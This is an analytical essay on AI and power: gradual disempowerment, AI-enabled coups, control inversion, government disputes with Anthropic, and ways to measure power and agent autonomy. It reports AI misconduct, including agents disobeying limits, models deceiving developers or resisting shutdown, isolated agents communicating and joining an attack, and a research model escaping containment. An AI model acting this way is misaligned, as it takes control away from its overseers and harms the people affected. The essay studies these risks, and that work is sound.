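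English kings noticed when they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war and was executed, and James II was driven out. If people were losing power to AI, they might fight over it too. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for leaving out this resistance. Their account includes feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it, so society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise for and against AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive, and thinks the process could branch, reverse or change suddenly. That makes a smooth decline less likely, though the people resisting might still lose.

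Davidson adds that a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond, perhaps with AI's help, whereas a takeover might be over before they could act. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, warns that "gradual" means gradual compared with a sudden takeover, and that the process might take only a few years.

People might also lose the ability to respond. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that see human judgement as slow and expensive, and so delegate more to AI. People then get less practice at making decisions and become less able to challenge the AI's decisions, even though they keep their votes and formal authority. In the housing charity, for example, advisers who had spent ten years approving the legal model's answers might no longer recognise a bad one.

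This mechanism is plausible, but the claim that it would be irreversible needs more support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence and every realistic means of getting it back, so dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control is not enough. The charity could train new advisers in a few years if it still had the money, somebody could still teach housing law, and the courts still let a person argue the case.

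## The power of a technology and the power of those who control it

Suppose the housing charity finds that its legal model has been steering tenants toward settling. The developer may have instructed it to, perhaps because a chain of landlords paid for the change. Or the model may have picked up the habit in training without anyone intending it. The tenants lose the same amount either way, but the charity needs a regulator who can act against the developer in the first case and an engineer in the second. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates the causes of AI catastrophes for a similar reason. Human misuse can begin with a system that works as intended, so preventing it may require different safeguards than preventing harm from AI with the wrong goals.

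### Tool or holder of power?

Under Lazar's test, a system very likely has power of its own if it can substantially affect people, could do otherwise, and no one else effectively controls it. Lazar judges the amount of power by its degree (how strongly and reliably it affects someone), its scope (how much of that person's life it reaches) and its concentration (how many people one party can affect). Lazar says little about when software can "do otherwise". If responding differently to different data is enough, nearly all software meets this condition, and whether a system has power of its own depends mostly on who effectively controls it.

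A social network's recommendation algorithm uses patterns it has learned to select the posts people see. It may change little in any one user's life, but it can reach billions of people. People at the company choose what the algorithm is optimised for, which is often keeping users engaged. According to Lazar, this objective helped spread radicalising misinformation, and Meta's researchers had long known about its bad effects. Meta presumably didn't want those effects, but it could have changed the objective. Lazar notes that Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk can affect millions of lives by adjusting a feed. Most of the power therefore belongs to the company, even if it uses that power carelessly.

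Now suppose a coding agent maintains the charity's software, and a programmer reads each change before accepting it. The agent could have written different code, and its code affects tenants, but the programmer can reject anything harmful, so the agent is a tool. If the agent starts producing 200 changes a day, the programmer may approve most of them unread. The programmer still has the authority to reject changes, but can't reject a fault that nobody has noticed. The charity then begins to lose effective control of the agent, although it can still switch the agent off.

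An agent that acts against instructions comes closer to having power of its own. Suppose the charity forbids an agent to touch its repairs fund, and the agent moves £500 out of the fund to pay a court fee. The agent has exercised a little power itself, because it could have reported the shortage instead and nobody controlled what it did. But it loses that power if the charity reverses the payment and shuts it down the next morning. Arguments about catastrophe depend on whether people could regain control, and one act of disobedience is poor evidence about that.

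A disobedient agent may also be obeying someone else. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, in *AI-enabled power grabs*, warns that developers might be able to build models with "secret loyalties", which appear to serve society but serve one person or a small group. If the developer had secretly told the agent to make that payment, the agent would look out of control to the charity even though it was working exactly as the developer intended.

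### The people in charge

In May 2023 a group of AI researchers and company leaders signed a statement that called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied that the greatest risks from past technologies came from the people who controlled them and used them to gain power and wealth. They argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do whatever people fear from a rogue AI, and much sooner. They also pointed out that some of the signatories ran AI companies and had proposed regulations that would strengthen their position.

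If this view is right, people will cause serious harm with AI before AI causes comparable harm by itself, and investigators will usually be able to trace the harm to someone's decision. A disaster caused by a system that nobody was directing would count against the view if no comparable misuse had come before it.

The claim about timing is plausible because a person can supply whatever planning and judgement a model lacks. A fraudster, for example, doesn't need an AI that can run the whole fraud. The argument from history is weaker because earlier technologies couldn't make plans, so people were bound to be the main danger. That record is little guide to one that can plan. Misuse could also come first without being the greater danger, if people could recover from it but not from a later loss of control. Lazar and colleagues relied partly on urgency, since they thought most signatories believed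 that runaway AI was some way off and would need a significant scientific advance. That is harder to assume now that Amodei, who runs one of the leading companies, thinks powerful AI could be very close.

### Rulers who need nobody

A dictator needs other people to give orders, carry them out and keep the accounts, and any of them may refuse, leak the plan or join a coup. Research on AI-enabled power grabs starts from the possibility that AI could do these people's work.

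Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt Weber's definition of power and set three conditions for the extreme case. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and their position must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. AI could help entrench a head of state by replacing the generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials they depend on, or the head of a company by replacing the board and executives they depend on. It could also replace soldiers and workers, who could then no longer exert pressure by refusing to fight or work. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this kind of leverage without anyone planning it, whereas a power grab is deliberate.

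80,000 Hours describes three ways people could use AI to seize power. A company could spread AI secretly loyal to it through the economy, the army and the government, or use AI it kept to itself to gain enough wealth and resources for a hostile takeover. Military commanders could use automated weapons that, unlike troops, would never mutiny against an unlawful order. Or a political leader, perhaps an elected one, could use AI for surveillance and law enforcement against rivals.

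If this is right, attempts to seize power should need fewer human accomplices as AI improves, and the danger should be greatest where one group has much better AI than everyone else. The argument would be weaker if rivals kept roughly equal AI, or if automated armies and ministries still needed many people who could refuse to cooperate, as they would today. But a ruler might only need to automate the posts whose holders could stop a coup, such as the commanders of the capital's garrison or the people who run its communications.

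According to a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, the plotters would also have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and couldn't easily have people keep it under control at the same time. A misaligned AI could keep the power it seized, so if the AI did hand it over, that would be some evidence that alignment was working. An attempted human takeover could therefore turn into an AI takeover, so the two risks are not mutually exclusive.

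### Dangerous in anyone's hands

In a talk on why experts disagree about existential risk, Michael Nielsen argues that the fundamental danger is the power artificial superintelligence would give to whoever or whatever used it, rather than AI escaping control. By superintelligence, he means systems that outperform people at virtually any cognitive task and can also act in the physical world.

The argument rests on Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis, that there may be some cheap, easily made technology capable of ending humanity. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin". Nobody knows of one yet, but the knowledge that brings benefits often brings weapons too. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to modern materials and medicine and also to the nuclear bomb. Superintelligence would speed up discovery and reduce the expertise and money that dangerous work requires. In the 1990s,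 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to bring about an apocalypse and killed dozens of people. A similar group with a superintelligent adviser would be far more competent.

Developers can train their models to refuse such a group, but Nielsen thinks this protection is unstable because other people can build models without it or remove it from existing ones. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain an openly available model to give much more help with pandemic agents. Nielsen thinks alignment research may do harm overall, because it makes AI easier to sell, which speeds up progress toward dangerous capabilities, and does nothing to stop someone else from building an unsafe model.

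On this view, the means of mass destruction should get cheaper as AI improves, even if every popular model is well behaved. The view would be wrong if there were no recipes for ruin, or if AI strengthened defences as fast as it helped attackers. Nielsen accepts that societies have coped with most new technologies by fixing problems as they arose, but doubts they could keep up with superintelligence.

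Nielsen's example of mirror bacteria supports both sides. These are hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones, and some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognise them. Many of the researchers working toward mirror life published a warning and publicly gave up the work. So plausible candidates for a recipe do exist, but researchers foresaw the danger of this one. A commenter on the talk suggests that an aligned superintelligence could also foresee such dangers and decline to develop them. That would help only if it, or its controllers, could stop everyone else's systems from developing them too. Anyone able to do that would have enormous power over other people, which is the danger studied in research on power grabs.

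### Power that nobody could hold

The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Control Inversion* that no one could use superintelligence to get what they want, at least not for long. People who worry about power grabs assume otherwise. Aguirre says people have meaningful control of a system only if they can understand it, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

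Aguirre gives three reasons why people would lose this control. If a system's aims conflicted with theirs, they would be in a contest with something faster and better at strategy. Even if its aims matched theirs perfectly, they couldn't follow what it was doing. And competition between companies and countries would push people to delegate more and more. To illustrate, Aguirre imagines a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the company's speed. During one eight-hour day for the executive, the staff work 400 hours, or ten ordinary working weeks. By the time the executive reads a report and replies, the decision it was about is long past.

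In the earlier *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) attributes the danger to a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, which would let AI replace people wholesale. *Control Inversion* argues that as AI gains these properties, it will give its users less power and absorb more itself. A race to build superintelligence would then be self-defeating, because the winner would only have introduced a power that no one could control.

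The slow executive would not lose all five kinds of control at once. Understanding and overriding decisions both take attention, which the executive lacks. Shutting the company down takes a single order, though the executive has to know when to give it and the staff have to obey. Someone who can't follow a system but can reliably stop it has lost much less control than someone who can do neither. And if the staff share the executive's aims, the executive may get everything they want, but only while the staff keep cooperating.

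If Aguirre is right, developers will find it harder to understand, correct and stop their systems as those systems become more autonomous, even when they seem to behave well. Aguirre would be wrong if people kept all five kinds of control over systems far more capable than themselves. Aguirre allows that this might be technically possible if developers proved mathematically that their designs were safe and expanded capabilities slowly, but says it would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities.

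*Control Inversion* also cites experiments in which models deceived their developers or resisted shutdown. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examines the quality of such evidence in 19 studies covering eight properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to self-replicate. It judges loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the strength of the evidence rather than an estimate of probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support. The two studies of self-replication conflicted, and the evidence leaned slightly against models understanding their own situation. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use.

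These findings don't confirm Aguirre's view, and they are only weak evidence against it. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and Uuk and colleagues think that researchers may not be able to get realistic evidence about the most dangerous properties without taking irresponsible risks. They also left out cases in which people gradually delegate control, which is how the slow executive loses control. They disagree with Aguirre in principle about whether a perfectly aligned system would remain controllable, which they think it would. But they count a developer as in control if it can reliably predict or steer a system, which is less demanding than Aguirre's five conditions.

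### The letter of 12 June

Several parties can control the same AI model in different ways, so "whoever controls AI" may not be one person or company. In June 2026, users of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, decided what to ask them, while Anthropic decided what the models would refuse to do and who could have an account. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that required an export licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use either model.

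According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law in Singling Out Anthropic’s Latest Models*, the government issued its order after Amazon researchers found a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards that could reveal weaknesses in websites. The order covered foreign nationals, in theory even Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic cut off everyone, including Americans. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, but that only approved American institutions could use Mythos that month. The models were as capable during the cutoff as before, but they gave no power to users who could not access them.

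At that month's G7 summit, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned of the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. The US government could do this only because people use the leading American models through their developers' own computers. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run a copy, and no government can recall those copies by sending a letter.

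Companies can also overrule governments. Lazar recalls that during the Covid-19 pandemic, Google and Apple designed the system that contact-tracing apps needed to work well on most phones. They chose a design that protected privacy but couldn't support the manual tracing done by health authorities. Lazar thinks the companies lacked the authority to make that choice, even if it was the right one. Lazar argues that power over people must serve a good purpose, follow a fair procedure and be used by someone with the proper authority.

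An elected government has a better claim to authority over AI than a company does, but the June order was weak on procedure because the government never published the letter, so outsiders couldn't examine or challenge its reasons. The wider system has the same problem. That month's executive order described government testing of advanced models as voluntary, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a licensing regime in practice, and notes that OpenAI seemed to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. In October the rules were still secret, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner 2026, Lawfare) listed basic uncertainties, such as which models they covered.

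### A model that might "fail to engage"

Anthropic's other dispute with the government was about control through training. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

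The statute covers the risk that someone may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit explains that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's worry that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage".

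The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, and held that the government didn't have to show malice. The law firm asks how far this reasoning extends, and whether a haulage contractor that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection would also be a security risk.

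The ruling fits Lazar's test quite well. If Claude refused an order during an operation, an officer might think the machine had taken control. But Claude would be following its training, and the majority treated the resulting risk as Anthropic's influence. The test also helps to separate shaping in advance what Claude would refuse from deciding what it did on a particular day. Anthropic could do only the first, which gave it less power than a commander has but enough to obstruct one.

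The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to punish an American company for openly building safety restrictions into its product. In August a California court had ruled against a separate designation under a different law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it lost.

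Both disputes support the claim that people's control over AI is already a serious matter, since the parties were fighting over who could direct or withhold a model. They provide little evidence about Aguirre's claim, which concerns far more capable systems. But they show how hard it may be to prevent an AI-enabled coup. 80,000 Hours wants military AI to have built-in safeguards against taking part in a coup, which would serve the same purpose as a soldier's refusal. A government that treats a developer's restrictions as a security risk may be unwilling to buy a model with such safeguards, or may insist on writing the safeguards itself.

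### Obedient to whom?

A predatory landlord would get little use from a legal model that invented half its citations. If the developer made the model reliable and obedient, it would become more useful to the landlord as well as to a charity. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe the same problem on a much larger scale in *Misalignment or misuse?*. They think that misaligned AGI could cause a catastrophe by pursuing its own goals, but that AGI aligned with its controllers' goals would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. They argue that many current alignment techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly increase the risk of misuse.

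They don't think the trade-off is unavoidable in principle. A developer could train the legal model to follow instructions but never to forge evidence, whoever asked. This would make it safer in the landlord's hands and no less useful to an honest charity. But someone has to choose the limits, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how fiercely people may fight over that choice. The limits also have to survive attempts to remove them, which is why Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend work on robustness. They also recommend AI control methods, such as monitoring a model in case it is misaligned, and above all good governance. Governance seems the most important for misuse, because a dictator could also use monitoring to keep an army of AI agents loyal.

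Limits that leave more to a model's judgement can make the model harder to correct. If it refuses any order it considers wrong, a would-be dictator will find it harder to use, but an honest controller will also find it harder to fix its mistakes. By Lazar's test, such a model would be closer to exercising power itself. A short list of absolute refusals avoids much of this problem, because people know in advance what the model won't do and can argue about whether the list is right.

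### One controller or many

If many people have powerful AI, none of them can easily dominate the others, but one reckless person may be enough to cause a disaster. Suppose, as an invented example, that each holder of a dangerous system independently has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe with it. The chance that at least one does so is about 0.5% with five holders and about 63% with 1,000 (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). This increase illustrates why Nielsen worries about proliferation. Someone who worries about coups would find five holders more frightening, because each has few rivals.

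The best policy therefore depends on the capability. Wide access to a good legal model would mostly help tenants stand up to landlords, and it is hard to see how one user could cause a catastrophe with it. Access to a system that could design a pandemic virus should be much more tightly restricted. 80,000 Hours recommends sharing powerful capabilities among several parties so that they can check one another, but warns that wide distribution has risks too. If Aguirre is right about superintelligence, neither sharing nor restricting access would work, because five governments could not control it any better than one.

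If people can still control a system, they can share that control without handing out more copies. One body could keep the model while several others had to approve its most dangerous uses. For military AI, 80,000 Hours suggests requiring several independent authorisations for extreme actions. It also wants companies to restrict and monitor their staff's use of models that follow any instruction, and to publish how their models are supposed to behave. Outsiders could then notice if a model started serving someone it shouldn't.

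Such arrangements work only for models that their developers don't release for download. In July 2026, according to the National Law Review, the US standards agency judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, to be about as capable as an American model released some six months earlier. If that gap persists, a committee with a veto over the best American model could restrict access to its capabilities for only about six months before people could get similar ones without the committee's approval.

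## How power can be measured in practice

The housing charity might want to know how much power its legal model and the model's developer each have. No instrument measures this, but social scientists have long tried to measure the power of voters, officials and countries. Some count an actor's resources, some count the outcomes the actor could secure, and others watch disputes to see who wins, though all of these methods can give badly wrong answers.

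### What 49 votes are worth

Suppose three people own a company. Ann has 50 votes, Bob has 49 and Cat has 1. Any decision needs 51 votes, so it can pass only if Ann and at least one of the others support it. Bob and Cat therefore have equal power over decisions, even though Bob has 49 times as many votes, and Ann has more power than Bob with only one more vote.

The Banzhaf index, which the lawyer John Banzhaf published in 1965, measures voting power. It counts how often each voter is critical across all the combinations of voters that could pass a decision. A voter is critical if the combination would fail without them.

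| Winning combination | Votes | Critical voters |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bob | 99 | Ann and Bob |
| Ann and Cat | 51 | Ann and Cat |
| All three | 100 | Ann |

Ann has three of the five entries in the last column, and Bob and Cat have one each. Their scores are therefore 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, so Bob's 49 votes give him no more power than Cat's single vote. If Ann sold Bob one share, his score would rise to 3/5 and hers would fall to 1/5.

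Banzhaf found a worse case on the governing board of Nassau County, New York. Its six members had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, and a measure needed 16 to pass. Any two of the top three could pass any measure, and the other three could never change a result despite having five votes between them.

The index has its own weakness, because it treats every combination as equally likely. If Ann and Cat hated each other and never voted the same way, Ann could win only with Bob. Ann and Bob would then each have half the power, and Cat would have none.

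### Rich countries and big countries

Researchers who compare countries often use the Composite Index of National Capability. It averages a country's shares of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military spending and military personnel. China overtook the United States on this index in the 1990s.

The political scientist Michael Beckley argued in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that such figures are misleading because they measure gross resources, not net. A country with a billion people has to feed, police and protect them, and only what is left over can be used against anyone else. In the mid-nineteenth century, China's economy was much larger than Britain's, but Britain won the Opium Wars. Beckley's rough measure of net resources is a country's gross domestic product (GDP) multiplied by its GDP per person. If two countries each produce 1,000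 units, the one with 10 people scores 100,000 and the one with 100 people scores 10,000. Beckley found that net measures predicted the outcomes of great powers' wars and disputes over two centuries better than gross ones did.

The formula is crude. It implies that a country loses power whenever it gains a resident who produces less than half the national average, even if that person joins the army. What counts as "left over" also depends on how much a government is willing to make its people suffer, since a ruler who lets them go hungry can spend more on weapons.

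The same problem arises with an AI company's computers. Most of its chips may be in use answering customers' questions, so counting them all overstates what the company could do tomorrow without hurting its business. But if it were willing to lose those customers, it could use all the chips for something else.

### Counting outcomes and watching fights

POWER and empowerment both measure what an agent could bring about. Measuring outcomes in this way avoids the mistake about Bob, because it counts what his votes can get. But it requires knowing what would happen in situations that may never arise. For example, if a tenant has asked for four repairs and got all four, this doesn't establish that the tenant has the power to secure repairs, because the landlord may just be kind and may refuse the first request that costs more than £200.

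Studying actual disputes requires less guesswork. For *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl studied decisions about redevelopment, schools and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut, and recorded whose proposals succeeded. But this method can miss the most powerful actors, because they may not have to fight. Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) compared two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed controls on air pollution in 1949, but Gary, where one company, U.S. Steel, dominated the economy, did not do so until 1962. The company had hardly taken part in the debate. Crenson argued that people in Gary expected it to object and so didn't raise the issue. A researcher who counted victories would have concluded that U.S. Steel had almost no power. However, it is hard to be sure why something didn't happen, and people in Gary may have worried more about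 jobs than pollution.

Records of conflicts between people and AI are also an incomplete measure of power. A model that has never resisted an order may be obedient, or it may never have been given an order it would resist. And if an office stops overruling its AI system because arguing with it takes too long, there will be no conflicts to record.

### How many goals can a person reach?

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed an outcome measure for people who live alongside AI. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) revised the measure and derived it from axioms. They want AI systems to aim at increasing it, but researchers can also use it just to estimate how much power people have.

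A goal here is a set of states of the world that a person might want, such as those in which the tenant still has the flat. For each goal *g*, the 2026 version calculates *C*, which is how well the person could attain the goal from state *s*:

- *C*(*s*, *g*) = 1 if *s* already meets the goal.
- *C*(*s*, *g*) = 0 if everything has ended and the goal is unmet.
- Otherwise, *C*(*s*, *g*) = γ × the average of *C* over the possible next states.

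As in POWER, γ is the discount rate, so a goal that the person is certain to reach in *t* steps gets γ^*t*. The probabilities of the next states depend on how the person would behave if they had that goal, including any mistakes they would make. They also depend on what the AI does and on what other people do, averaged over the goals those people might have. The calculation doesn't require the AI to guess what anyone actually wants.

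The person's power in bits is then:

*I*(*s*) = log₂ Σ *C*(*s*, *g*)^ζ

The sum covers all possible goals. If a tenant can choose among *k* goals and attain any of them with certainty and without delay, each adds 1 to the sum, so the tenant's power is log₂ *k*. That is one bit for two goals and three bits for eight.

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Suppose the tenant chooses between two coin tosses instead of two certain outcomes, and the tosses lead to four different outcomes in total. The tenant can attain each of the four with probability ½, and 4 × (½)² = 1, which gives zero bits. With ζ = 1, the coin tosses would give as many bits as the two certain outcomes.

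Heitzig and Potham show that this formula follows from a short list of axioms. These do most of the work:

- No goal counts for more than any other.
- Adding a goal that the person can never reach doesn't change their power.
- Making an easier goal more attainable, at the equal expense of a harder one, increases power. This is why ζ must exceed 1.
- Delaying everything equally never changes which of two situations gives a person more power.
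- If someone faces two unrelated situations at once, the power they have in each adds up. This is where the logarithm comes from.

Some of these are debatable. If no goal counts for more than any other, a choice of eight flavours of crisps is worth as much as a choice of eight homes. The board of seven useless switches, from another paper Heitzig co-wrote, would also score well if the list of goals included every setting of the switches. Because of the axiom about easier goals, measured power can rise even when an unlikely goal becomes impossible. Suppose a tenant has an 80% chance of staying in the flat and a 10% chance of getting a new kitchen, depending on which they aim for. If the chances become 90% and zero, the sum rises from 0.65 to 0.81, even though a tenant who cares only about the kitchen can no longer get it.

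### Too many options

Because the measure allows for mistakes, more options can mean less power. Suppose a person is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any other single option. With five options, they get what they want 83% of the time and have 1.8 bits of power. With about 20 options, they get it only half the time, but power peaks at 2.4 bits because the extra options more than make up for the mistakes. With 100 options, power drops to 1.5 bits. Empowerment, by contrast, would keep rising with the number of options.

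A robot can also increase a person's power by asking for confirmation. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person orders a robot to do A or B and gives the wrong order 10% of the time. If γ is 0.99 and the robot obeys at once, *C* is 0.89 for each goal. If the robot asks the person to confirm and starts again when the answers don't match, *C* rises to 0.96. A second confirmation would lower *C* slightly, because the extra delay would reduce it more than catching the remaining mistakes would raise it.

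### Adding up different people's power

To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use another formula:

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*)

This sum has one term for each person, and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with little power. If ξ is 1 and everyone's options are certain, each person's term is 1 divided by their number of options. A smaller sum means a higher *P*.

For two people with two options each, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If one of them is left with a single option, that person alone adds 1, so *P* falls however many options the other person gets. Heitzig and Potham intend this to protect a person's last choice, but with ξ = 1, the protection fails with three people. If they have two options each, the sum is 1.5. If one is then left with a single option and the others go up to five each, the sum drops to 1 + ⅕ + ⅕ = 1.4, so *P* rises. Setting ξ to 2 would prevent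 this, but the same problem could occur in a larger group.

Adding a person always increases the sum and lowers *P*, even if nobody else loses anything, so *P* can't be used to compare a town with a city. Heitzig and Potham expect such difficulties in large populations, along with disputes about who counts as human.

### A key, a door and five runs

The 2025 paper includes a small simulation of a robot and a person in a grid. Part of the grid is behind a locked door that the person can't open. Any open square might be the person's goal, and the robot is rewarded only for increasing the person's power. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

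That is encouraging, because nobody told the robot to help with the door or told it where the person wanted to go. But the simulation included only one person, so it couldn't test the formula for combining people's power, and the 2026 paper contains no experiments.

Using the measure outside a grid world would require a model of how the world works and how people would pursue each possible goal. Heitzig and Potham warn that convenient but inaccurate models could lead to "wishful thinking". They also expect that a system built to maximise the measure might give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped people reach more goals.

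Like the pizza test, the measure takes the AI's behaviour as given, so depending on a deferential AI wouldn't lower anyone's score. As a partial remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest assuming that the AI has a small chance of starting to act at random or even against people's power. The score would then fall as people became more dependent on it.

### What to measure in an AI system and its controllers

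Nobody has a model of the world good enough to calculate such a score for a real town, but for now the charity could collect cruder figures. It would need separate figures for the AI model and its developer, since a tightly restricted model can still give its developer a lot of power.

| Indicator | For the AI system | For its controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Tools and accounts it has permission to use, and those it can get without permission | Whose systems and data they can reach through it |
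| Money and computing power | What it can spend without asking | What they could redirect, and what they would lose by doing so |
| Time without review | How long it acts before a person looks | How long they could change it before outsiders noticed |
| Speed of stopping | Time from a harmful act to the last output | Time for a court, regulator or rival to stop them |
| Cost of doing without | What users lose if it goes | What customers lose by switching supplier |
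| Share of decisions | How often its output determines the result | How many results they can shift with one change |

### Access

The charity can list the access it grants by looking at the agent's permissions. For agents in general, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models, and used Claude to classify them. About 80% of the actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still nearly 8,000 actions. Anthropic often couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

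An agent's permissions can badly understate its power, because they list only the access it is supposed to have. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated anyway, and that about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

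Measuring what access an agent could obtain requires letting it try. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet and contact agents they should be isolated from. As with other capability tests, a success is more informative than a failure. Experiments such as SysAdmin instead measure whether a model takes extra access without being asked.

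Outsiders rarely see what AI agents can access inside the companies that build them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) piloted an assessment of the risks from such agents, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part.

### Money and computing power

Mythos used about $100,000 worth of computing to attack HAWK, but Anthropic decided to spend the money. A large bill is therefore evidence of the controller's resources. It would be evidence of the model's own power only if the model could have spent the money on something else.

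Some agents may have a little of this freedom. Anthropic's sample includes a group of actions in which agents traded cryptocurrency for profit. Claude rated this group's autonomy at 7.7 out of 10 on average, but Anthropic couldn't confirm that the trades took place. So even the model's developer doesn't know how much money these agents control. Their owners presumably do, and a regulator could ask them for the spending limit on each account.

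### Time without review

Anthropic can measure how long Claude works in Claude Code, its programming agent, before Claude stops or somebody interrupts it. At the start of 2026, the median was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of these stretches lasted more than 45 minutes, up from less than 25 minutes about three months earlier. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks it came partly from people trusting existing models with more work. These figures are old for such a fast-changing product, and by late 2026 Fable 5.2 had worked on its operating system for eight days.

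Longer stretches of work don't always mean less supervision. New Claude Code users let it act without approving each step about 20% of the time, while people with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. But the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch for problems instead of checking every step.

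Anthropic's data on its customers' agents are more worrying. A person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% of those on complex ones, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot.

How long an agent works without review mostly measures how much its controllers have delegated. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a choice developers make, separate from capability, and defines five levels by the role left to the user. The charity, for example, could require approval for every letter even if its agent could run a whole case alone. Time without review also needs to be considered together with access, because an agent can do more harm in one second with a bank account than in an hour with a draft document.

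### Speed of stopping

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a system for stopping models on its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that a model's output stops 35 seconds after the decision to intervene. Every research job needs the system's permission to get output from a model, and if the system breaks down, all jobs lose that permission. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the delay occurs because the system stores permissions temporarily to handle the number of requests. OpenAI uses other methods to shut down the models it provides to the public.

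The 35-second limit covers only the last stage, after people or monitoring software have noticed the problem and decided to act. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September a research model that was supposed to be offline contacted an outside chatbot. An alarm went off within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. If the person had ordered a stop on seeing the alarm, and the 35-second limit had applied, the model would still have had up to about 18 minutes before it was stopped.

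Stopping a model's output also does not undo its earlier actions. Emails it has sent stay sent, and a program it started on someone else's computer may keep running. The most useful figure would be the time from a harmful act until its effects stop spreading, but that is much harder to measure than the 35-second figure.

The best evidence of how much power controllers have is the Commerce Department's letter of 12 June, which showed that a government can quickly stop a company from supplying a model. A charity that uses a model and thinks the developer is misusing it can only cancel its own account.

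### Cost of doing without

An AI system has little power over people who could easily do without it. The charity could measure how much it depends on the legal model by switching the model off for a week and counting how many tenants its advisers have to turn away. It should repeat the test every year, because its dependence could grow if the advisers lose practice at working without the model.

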